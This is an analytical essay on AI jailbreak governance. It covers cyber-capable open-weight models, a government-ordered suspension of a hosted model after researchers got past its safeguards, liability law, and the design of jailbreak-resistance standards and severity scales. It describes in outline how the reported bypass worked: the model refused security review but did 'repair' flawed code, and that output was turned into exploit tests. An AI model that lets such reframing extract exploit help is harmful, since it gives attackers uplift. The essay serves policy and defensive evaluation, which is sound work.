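In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. This was sensible while the models added little to the risk, because the government could gather evidence and reconsider. But the policy relies on the government noticing a dangerous model before its release, since restrictions imposed afterward apply only to future models. Monitoring is also difficult after release, because nobody has a complete record of who is running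 an open model or why.

GLM-5.3 illustrates the problem. CAISI, the US government's testing body, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September 2026, the month after its release. Kumari reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in a test of attacks on the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept restricted, built 56. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

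These results don't show how much damage GLM-5.3 has done. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, and that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the weights had been out for little more than a month, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later blamed open models for part of the rise in attacks, though not GLM-5.3 in particular. Fasano and colleagues accept that the same abilities can help defenders.

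Few people in the debate openly want to ban open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral, although critics suspect them of leading the opposition. Amodei wants the US to restrict exports of powerful chips, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The Hindustan Times objects that these measures favour companies that already have the computing power. This criticism is fair for the chip restrictions, but a testing rule that covered only the most capable models would spare most small developers.

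In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. A ban would reduce the benefits of these models but do little about the harm, because criminals could still download them. Hedlin argues instead that the US should make safer open models a national priority, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones. Law-abiding companies might well switch, but attackers would keep using whichever model helped them most.

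Most of the capable open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are Chinese, so Chinese government policy matters a great deal. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. If China required safety tests before release, that could do more to limit dangerous open models than any American rule about who may use them.

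## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the powers of governments

The provider of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone, so a government can take the model offline by acting against a single company. The United States did this in June 2026, when a jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. No other jailbreak has taken such a widely used model offline.

### How Fable 5 went offline

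Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government of its plans several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon warned officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the administration had asked the company for feedback.

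Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and demanded that Anthropic take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

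Amazon's researchers had tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with planted flaws, according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

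### The government's case

The government explained its reasons mainly through unnamed officials and a post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the cyber abilities of Mythos. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He presented all this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand.

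*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) quotes a senior official blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" and reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If so, the jailbreak was very serious. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had put Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". This suggests officials consulted specialists before acting, but it doesn't show how severe the NSA thought the problem was.

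Officials could also draw on Anthropic's own judgement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company considered the same model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards.

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. But that suspicion would help explain why the order also covered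 Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Sacks denied any connection to the earlier dispute. Amazon, at least, had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, although it also develops competing models.

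### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak for which the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company says the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix a problem, which contradicts Sacks.

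Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep those abilities from attackers.

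Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and the order had just removed its newest product. But anyone with Amazon's report can easily repeat the comparison, so a false claim would have been risky.

Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with the company. She argued that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, and that developers couldn't block such requests without making their models worse at repairing software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris said her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence of how much defenders valued these models than of how serious the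 jailbreak was.

Anthropic's tests also leave open whether the technique would have worked on harder tasks. They show only that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to do. If asking a model to repair code can make it find flaws, a better model might find flaws that weaker ones miss, and an attacker could use the technique on software whose flaws nobody had yet discovered. To rule this out, someone would have to test the technique on problems that Mythos 5 could solve and older models could not.

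There was already other evidence that experts could get past Fable 5's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, according to which Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts by itself. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The Institute's jailbreak still seems at least as worrying as Amazon's technique, because it worked in the kind of long task that a serious cyberattack requires.

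Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases in the industry. But an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos. That standard is more reasonable than recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak, but the government applied it inconsistently. GPT-5.5 remained available, although the AI Security Institute had found it about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview.

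### Pliny's claim and the disagreement over severity

A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards using several AI agents, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). He reported getting harmful content about cybersecurity and chemistry, which would suggest a broader weakness than the one Amazon found. Anthropic denied that his examples proved a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. CyberScoop says that claims by Amazon and an unnamed researcher reportedly alarmed the administration, but officials' accounts focus on Amazon.

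Industry and government had no agreed scale for jailbreak severity, so people described the situation in incompatible ways. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that Fable 5's protection against use in cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*). Moussouris denied that Amazon's technique was a bypass. After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale.

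### How Fable 5 came back

The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, he withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

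The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that this hurts the organisations that most need help, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos. She had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. The 99% figure suggests that Anthropic could at least block it, but the false alarms support her warning about the drawbacks.

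Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department had ordered a model withdrawn over a jailbreak even though its own specialists thought highly of the original safeguards.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release. Its technical staff will work with the testers. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide computing power for joint research. These measures could prevent another hurried decision, but they are promises by one company.

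### Whether the suspension was justified

The worked example shows roughly how confident officials needed to be that the jailbreak was serious. Suppose they thought it was either minor, so that Fable 5 still resembled the strongly guarded model, or broad and easy to use, so that Fable 5 now resembled the weakly guarded one. At an uplift of 0.0001, the expected harm is $10 million a year in the first case and $810 million in the second, compared with a benefit of $500 million. Suspending the model is then worthwhile only if the probability of the second case is above about 61%. If uplift is ten times higher, the threshold falls to 5%.

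Officials who believed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos could therefore reasonably have suspended Fable 5 for a few days on weak evidence. Their case became much weaker once Anthropic told them that other models could do the same things, because they could have checked this quickly. The suspension also did harm that the example leaves out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies that had built Fable 5 into their own systems could lose service even if all their staff were American.

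A narrower response might have worked. Anthropic could have sent all security and code-repair requests to Opus 4.8 while it investigated, and left Fable 5 available for everything else. Programmers would have temporarily lost the better model for that work. Anthropic could have offered this, and the government could have proposed it instead of demanding a complete withdrawal within 90 minutes.

In practice, the government required Anthropic to repair a known jailbreak before offering Fable 5 again. Even Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. The government allowed the model to return although Anthropic openly said that no model could be made immune to jailbreaks, so the case doesn't set a precedent for withdrawing every model that people can jailbreak. Requiring a repair first is a sensible rule for serious jailbreaks, but Amazon's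 report was a poor case for applying it.

### What the US government can require

One week before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes its framework for the most capable models as voluntary. Officials can examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Officials can use this time to test safeguards, but the voluntary framework does not let them force a developer to make those safeguards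 harder to bypass.

The order also divided the testing of models among several security agencies, including the NSA, instead of giving CAISI the central role. The Center for AI Safety says that officials reportedly told CAISI a few days later to stop publishing its evaluations, though CAISI published assessments of Chinese models later in the year. If the government acts against a model but keeps its tests secret, outsiders can't judge whether the action was proportionate.

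Lutnick's letter, by contrast, was compulsory and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

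Both grounds are open to challenge. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have this power. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's authority.

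Even if the order was lawful, export controls are a poor way to set a standard for jailbreak resistance. Neither legal ground includes a threshold for how hard a model's safeguards must be to bypass, so developers cannot know in advance whether their models will pass. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what criteria the department would use to restore access and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Export controls also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

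The threat of such an order can influence companies that never receive one. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another AI developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the Fable 5 dispute told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

Several people have called for a more predictable process. CNAS proposes a permanent one, in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response to match the risk, from a repair to identity checks to complete withdrawal of the model. Under this process, officials would have compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 before deciding what to do.

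Warner wants Congress to pass a law on the testing and approval of advanced models. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. A draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of the leading developers. It would also override state laws on AI development, but not those on deployment, so it could weaken some existing rules.

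### The European Union and the American states

The European Union has clearer powers over advanced models. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carry this risk. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It sets no limit on how often a jailbreak may succeed. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

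The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and retraining as examples of such pressure. Companies must take the form of release into account, so refusals that anyone can remove from an open-weight model should count for little. They must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and not release a model that exceeds it. Each company proposes that level itself, and the word "sufficiently" gives both companies and regulators a lot of room for interpretation.

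California relies mainly on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the Act doesn't let officials order a company to withdraw a model. It also doesn't set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but a jailbreak that hasn't yet caused serious harm usually wouldn't qualify.

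The California law also contains a version of the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer could cite a textbook that contains the same information, but citing a rival's model would not be enough. This partly prevents developers from citing one another's models to argue that none of them adds much risk.

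New York came closer to a rule against releasing poorly guarded models. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach instead and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

A published plan is not good evidence that a model's safeguards work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample plan based mainly on the EU Code and partly on the California law, but warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. A regulator who wants to know whether a model resists jailbreaks still has to test it or require someone else to.

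### Legal liability for harm done through a jailbreak

A victim of a jailbroken model might also sue its developer. In the United States, the most likely claim is negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. The developer could reply that the attacker, who committed the crime, was responsible. This defense often works, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime is no excuse if its likelihood is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

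Developers would find it hard to argue that a jailbreak was unforeseeable, since Anthropic itself says that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. But developers are not automatically liable for every foreseeable crime, because a court would also ask whether their precautions were reasonable. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the worked example, strong safeguards cost $50 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm at the higher uplift, so a developer that left them out would probably look negligent. FAR.AI's finding that known defences existed for every weakness it discovered would also help a victim's case.

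It would be harder to prove that the model caused the harm. Civil courts usually ask whether proper care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose a model multiplies attackers' chance of success by 1.42, the estimate from the trial with laboratory novices. Then only about 30% of successful attacks using the model would have failed without it. Statistics alone would not be enough to win the case unless the model more than doubled the chance of success. Records of the attacker's conversations with the model could be better evidence, but they may not exist if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately.

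American courts have started to consider similar questions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product in unforeseeable ways and broken terms of use that forbid bypassing its safeguards. This defence would be weaker against someone harmed by another user's jailbreak, because that person may never have agreed to the terms.

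A victim could also argue that the model is a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but American courts have not settled whether AI models count as products.

European law is clearer on this point. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and a developer's liability for a defect is not reduced if a third party also contributed to the harm. It is unclear whether a successful jailbreak shows that a model is defective, since no model resists every attack. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company that lost money in a cyberattack would need another kind of claim. The directive exempts free and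 open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect some developers of open-weight models.

Suppose Anthropic had ignored Amazon's report and a criminal had then used the technique to attack an American hospital. Anthropic could not have called the attack unforeseeable. But if GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would have found the same flaw, the hospital might not have been able to prove that Fable 5 made any difference. The developer of either of those models could have raised the same defense if the criminal had used its model instead. When several models offer the same dangerous help, the victim may therefore be unable to recover damages from any of their developers.

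## What a deployment standard for refusals would specify

A developer can read the EU's Code of Practice, California's law on frontier AI and the American export order on Claude Fable 5 without learning how well a model's refusals have to hold. A deployment standard would supply a rule that outsiders could check before release. It would have to specify:

1. the requests that a model must refuse
2. the level of capability at which this duty begins
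3. the attacker that the test imitates
4. the measure of resistance and the pass mark
5. a limit on over-refusal
6. who does the testing
7. when they repeat it
8. what the developer must do after a failure

None of the main drafts covers the whole list. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a pass mark for resistance to known attacks. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have each proposed a scale for rating already discovered jailbreaks. Researchers have also developed safety cases, which connect test results to a release decision.

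### Requests that a model must refuse

A standard should require testing refusals with requests that have no plausible honest purpose. Otherwise, a developer could fail the test because its model helps with useful work. FAR.AI built the dataset *ClearHarm* partly because many questions in other jailbreak tests are ambiguous, and some developers' policies permit answering them.

When choosing half of the requests in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI excluded any whose harm depended on the user's stated purpose. For example, a request for a gun to attack a crowd becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun once the user leaves out the reason. The two outside experts who rated each request agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other subjects, probably because harmful procedures in those fields overlap more with industrial and educational ones. A very strict pass mark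 is therefore easier to justify for biology than for chemistry.

Computer security needs a different approach, because nearly every ability in the field is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic prohibits help with ransomware outright, because attackers would gain far more from it than defenders, but expects to block exploit development only until it can better identify trustworthy users. A standard could copy this division by requiring a model to refuse all requests for help with ransomware, and to refuse requests for help with exploits from anyone without vetted access.

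The usual list of dangerous subjects may be too short. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist acts. The US government's testing agreements with developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so they miss much of this kind of help. A standard should still cover help with planning a shooting, but with a looser pass mark, because such help could kill far fewer people than help with a pandemic virus.

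### The capability that triggers the duty

A model that is too weak to help an attacker doesn't need strong refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers' own rules typically set capability thresholds. A developer must add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. Testers therefore need to measure what the model can do with its safeguards switched off.

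A Frontier Model Forum paper on biology tests distinguishes three main methods. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that are easy to repeat. In red-team exercises, people interact with the model and try to draw out harmful abilities. Controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. Only controlled studies measure uplift directly, but they are slow, so a standard could screen models with a cheap benchmark and require a controlled study when a model scores above a set level.

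CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains why a benchmark score is not enough. It compares the path to an attack to a ladder on which each attacker already has some of the rungs, so a model matters if it supplies missing ones. A high-scoring model might make little difference if the test covers things the attacker could already do, or if the attacker still lacks several other rungs. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that hacking benchmarks provide little evidence of how often attackers could use an ability in practice or how much damage they would do.

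The trigger also needs a margin, because capability can rise quickly between releases. OpenAI's score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The strongest safeguards that FAR.AI tested seem to have taken more than a year to develop, so a developer that started work only after its model crossed the threshold would be far too late.

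The United States has started to define an official trigger. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to create a classified process for testing advanced cyber abilities. Agencies must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the tests, but it keeps outsiders from checking whether officials apply the threshold consistently. The trigger covers only cyber abilities.

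### The attacker that the test imitates

The Forum's cyber report considers attackers ranging from novices to advanced persistent threats, well-resourced groups that often work for governments. Since a government can hire experts for months, a standard for refusals should mainly aim to stop individuals and small groups, and it should state this limit openly.

A novice at making weapons can still be experienced at jailbreaking. AI Frontiers cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. A test that simulates only untrained users making direct requests would miss these people.

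The Minimal Standard assumes an attacker who knows the common techniques and can combine them, but doesn't adapt to the particular model. FAR.AI calls such attacks static. A static attack can include a second message, as long as its wording was fixed in advance. FAR.AI rewrote most of the public techniques it used, because providers often block the exact wording of widely circulated prompts.

A minimum standard can reasonably leave out adaptive attacks. But for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, a standard should also require skilled people to spend a fixed number of hours trying to break the safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute's experts do.

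A standard should require a model to pass at every setting the developer offers, and with tools switched on if the public version has them. Models that reason for longer before they answer are generally harder to jailbreak, and FAR.AI ran most of its tests at or near the highest reasoning setting. A failure there is strong evidence of weakness, but an attacker can choose a lower setting.

### The measure and the pass mark

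Under the Minimal Standard, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI uses three automated graders to decide whether an answer is usable. The answer must comply with the request, address the attacker's actual goal and contain at least half of the harmful content the graders look for. A combination is reliable if it gets usable answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

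This pass mark suits a minimum standard because a few badly written test questions will not change the result, but it is too lenient to be the only requirement. A model would pass even if a jailbreak worked on 70% of biology requests, and an attacker who asked ten questions would then get about seven answers.

The formula for expected harm can produce a stricter limit. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $50 million of expected harm a year from a model and gives the developer no credit for monitoring. The largest acceptable share of attackers who get past the safeguards is then

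p = $50 million / (N × u × L)

With 1,000 attackers a year and a loss of $10 billion per successful attack, as in the earlier worked example, safeguards can let through at most 50% of attackers at an uplift of 0.00001, 5% at 0.0001 and 0.5% at 0.001. When a model becomes ten times more useful to attackers, its safeguards can let through only a tenth as many. A single pass mark for every model would therefore be too strict for weak models or too lax for strong ones.

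A strict pass mark also requires a large test. Under the 3/n rule behind FAR.AI's minimum prices, testers can conclude that fewer than about 1% of attacks would succeed if 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail. To conclude that fewer than 0.1% would succeed, they need about 3,000 failures and no successes. They still need a way to convert the success rate per attack into p, which is a share of attackers, because one attacker may try hundreds of times.

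MLCommons uses a different measure, the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety rating under ordinary conditions and its rating under attack. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack. The gap is informative but would make a poor pass mark. A model that falls from 60% safe answers to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95% to 85%, but gives more harmful answers in both conditions.

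### A limit on over-refusal

The Minimal Standard has no limit on over-refusal, so a developer in a hurry could pass the chemistry part with a model that refused every question about chemistry and was therefore useless to chemists.

Scale AI's *Fortress* tests for this by pairing each of its more than 1,000 harmful prompts with a similar harmless one. Each model gets one score for how much risky content it produces and another for how often it refuses the harmless prompts. Scale AI reports both scores but ranks models only by the first, so a model can rank first while refusing many legitimate requests. A deployment standard should instead require models to meet a threshold on both scores.

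Anthropic's list of benign security work would be a good source of harmless test requests. It includes debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. Testers should report results separately for specialists, who face far more mistaken blocks than the average user. A regulator might, for instance, allow mistaken blocks on 1% of ordinary programming requests and 5% of security specialists' benign requests. The limit could be higher in virology, where mistaken blocks harm fewer people and a missed attack could do more damage.

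### Who tests, and how often

*Guardrails Under Test* complains that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and don't have to publish the results. Developers still need to run tests, because they know their systems best and can fix problems before release. But an independent tester should choose the final set of attacks and decide whether the model passes.

Testers can be partly independent. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in Gray Swan's rankings. A standard could require testers to disclose who pays them and have a government body repeat a sample of their tests.

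FAR.AI's handling of its results shows how a tester can tell the public how models performed without giving attackers the exact prompts. It gave the companies an unredacted report before releasing the public version, and it offers the unredacted report on request to governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers.

Tests go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested the latest available models from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. Two weeks later, three of the companies had newer flagships available, so FAR.AI had to test again. It plans to update its leaderboard with each major release.

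A standard should require a new test for each new model, after any substantial change to the safeguards, after someone discovers a new class of attack, and at fixed intervals. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026 without releasing a new model, and a change like that can make an earlier passing result meaningless. METR's (2025) sample safety plan includes independent external assessors in the part on monitoring after release.

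### Rating a jailbreak that someone has found

Even a model that passes will probably be jailbroken later, so the standard has to specify how urgently the developer should respond. Security teams already rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers an equivalent for AI.

Anthropic published a first draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale at the start of July 2026, when Fable 5 returned. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risk from a bypass. It has five levels: none, low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

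Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It is highest when the model works at the level of an expert or greatly speeds experts up, and lower when the attacker needs expertise to pick the good answers from the bad.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works.
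- Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

If capability gain is zero, the raters stop and assign the lowest level. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Raters can raise it, for example when a fix will take a long time or when the jailbreak has exposed a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. They cannot lower it, which is a sensible precaution when the developer is grading its own model.

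Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software, to show how disclosure removes uplift. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high for capability gain. A jailbreak that does so today scores zero and gets the lowest level, even though the model does the same thing.

A moving baseline is the right way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it also means that a jailbreak can be rated less severe as other companies release models that are easy to jailbreak. A standard could prevent this by excluding from the baseline anything that another hosted model provides only when jailbroken, much as California's law does not let a developer cite a rival's model.

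Kumari reports that the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026 and invited comments until 21 December. The framework has separate scores for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. According to Tom's Hardware, the capability gain score sets a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating.

The ceiling corrects a weakness of simple addition. Suppose one jailbreak gives attackers very little but is broad, easy to use and public, with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 3. Another gives them almost everything an unguarded model could but is narrower and harder to find, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1. Addition ranks the first higher, with ten points to seven. But uplift multiplies the other terms in the formula for expected harm, so a rating capped by capability gain is closer to that formula than a plain sum is.

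### From a rating to a decision

A hypothetical case shows how a rating can help with a decision. A company runs a hosted model with strong safeguards. A researcher privately reports a technique that gets the model to help with writing ransomware and breaking into industrial control systems. The answers are somewhat worse than those from a model without safeguards. The researcher took 30 hours to find the technique, but anyone who has it can use it by pasting in some text.

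On the Forum's scale, a rater might give the technique 2 for capability gain, 3 for scope, 3 for ease of deployment and 1 for ease of discovery. If someone posts it online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the other scores stay the same.

The company expects a repair to take 14 days. Until then, it can keep the model running as usual, restrict it by sending all security-related requests to a weaker model, or withdraw it. Suppose the model is worth $500 million a year, 1,000 people a year try to misuse it, the jailbreak gives an uplift of 0.0003, and a successful attack costs $10 billion. Monitoring stops half of the attackers in time. The share of attackers who get past the safeguards is 5% while the technique is secret and 90% once it is public. Restriction loses 20% of the benefit and prevents 95% of the harm.

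The table gives the results for the 14 days in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Decision | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Keep | 19.2 | 2.9 | +16.3 |
| Secret | Restrict | 15.3 | 0.1 | +15.2 |
| Public | Keep | 19.2 | 51.8 | −32.6 |
| Public | Restrict | 15.3 | 2.6 | +12.8 |
| Either | Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |

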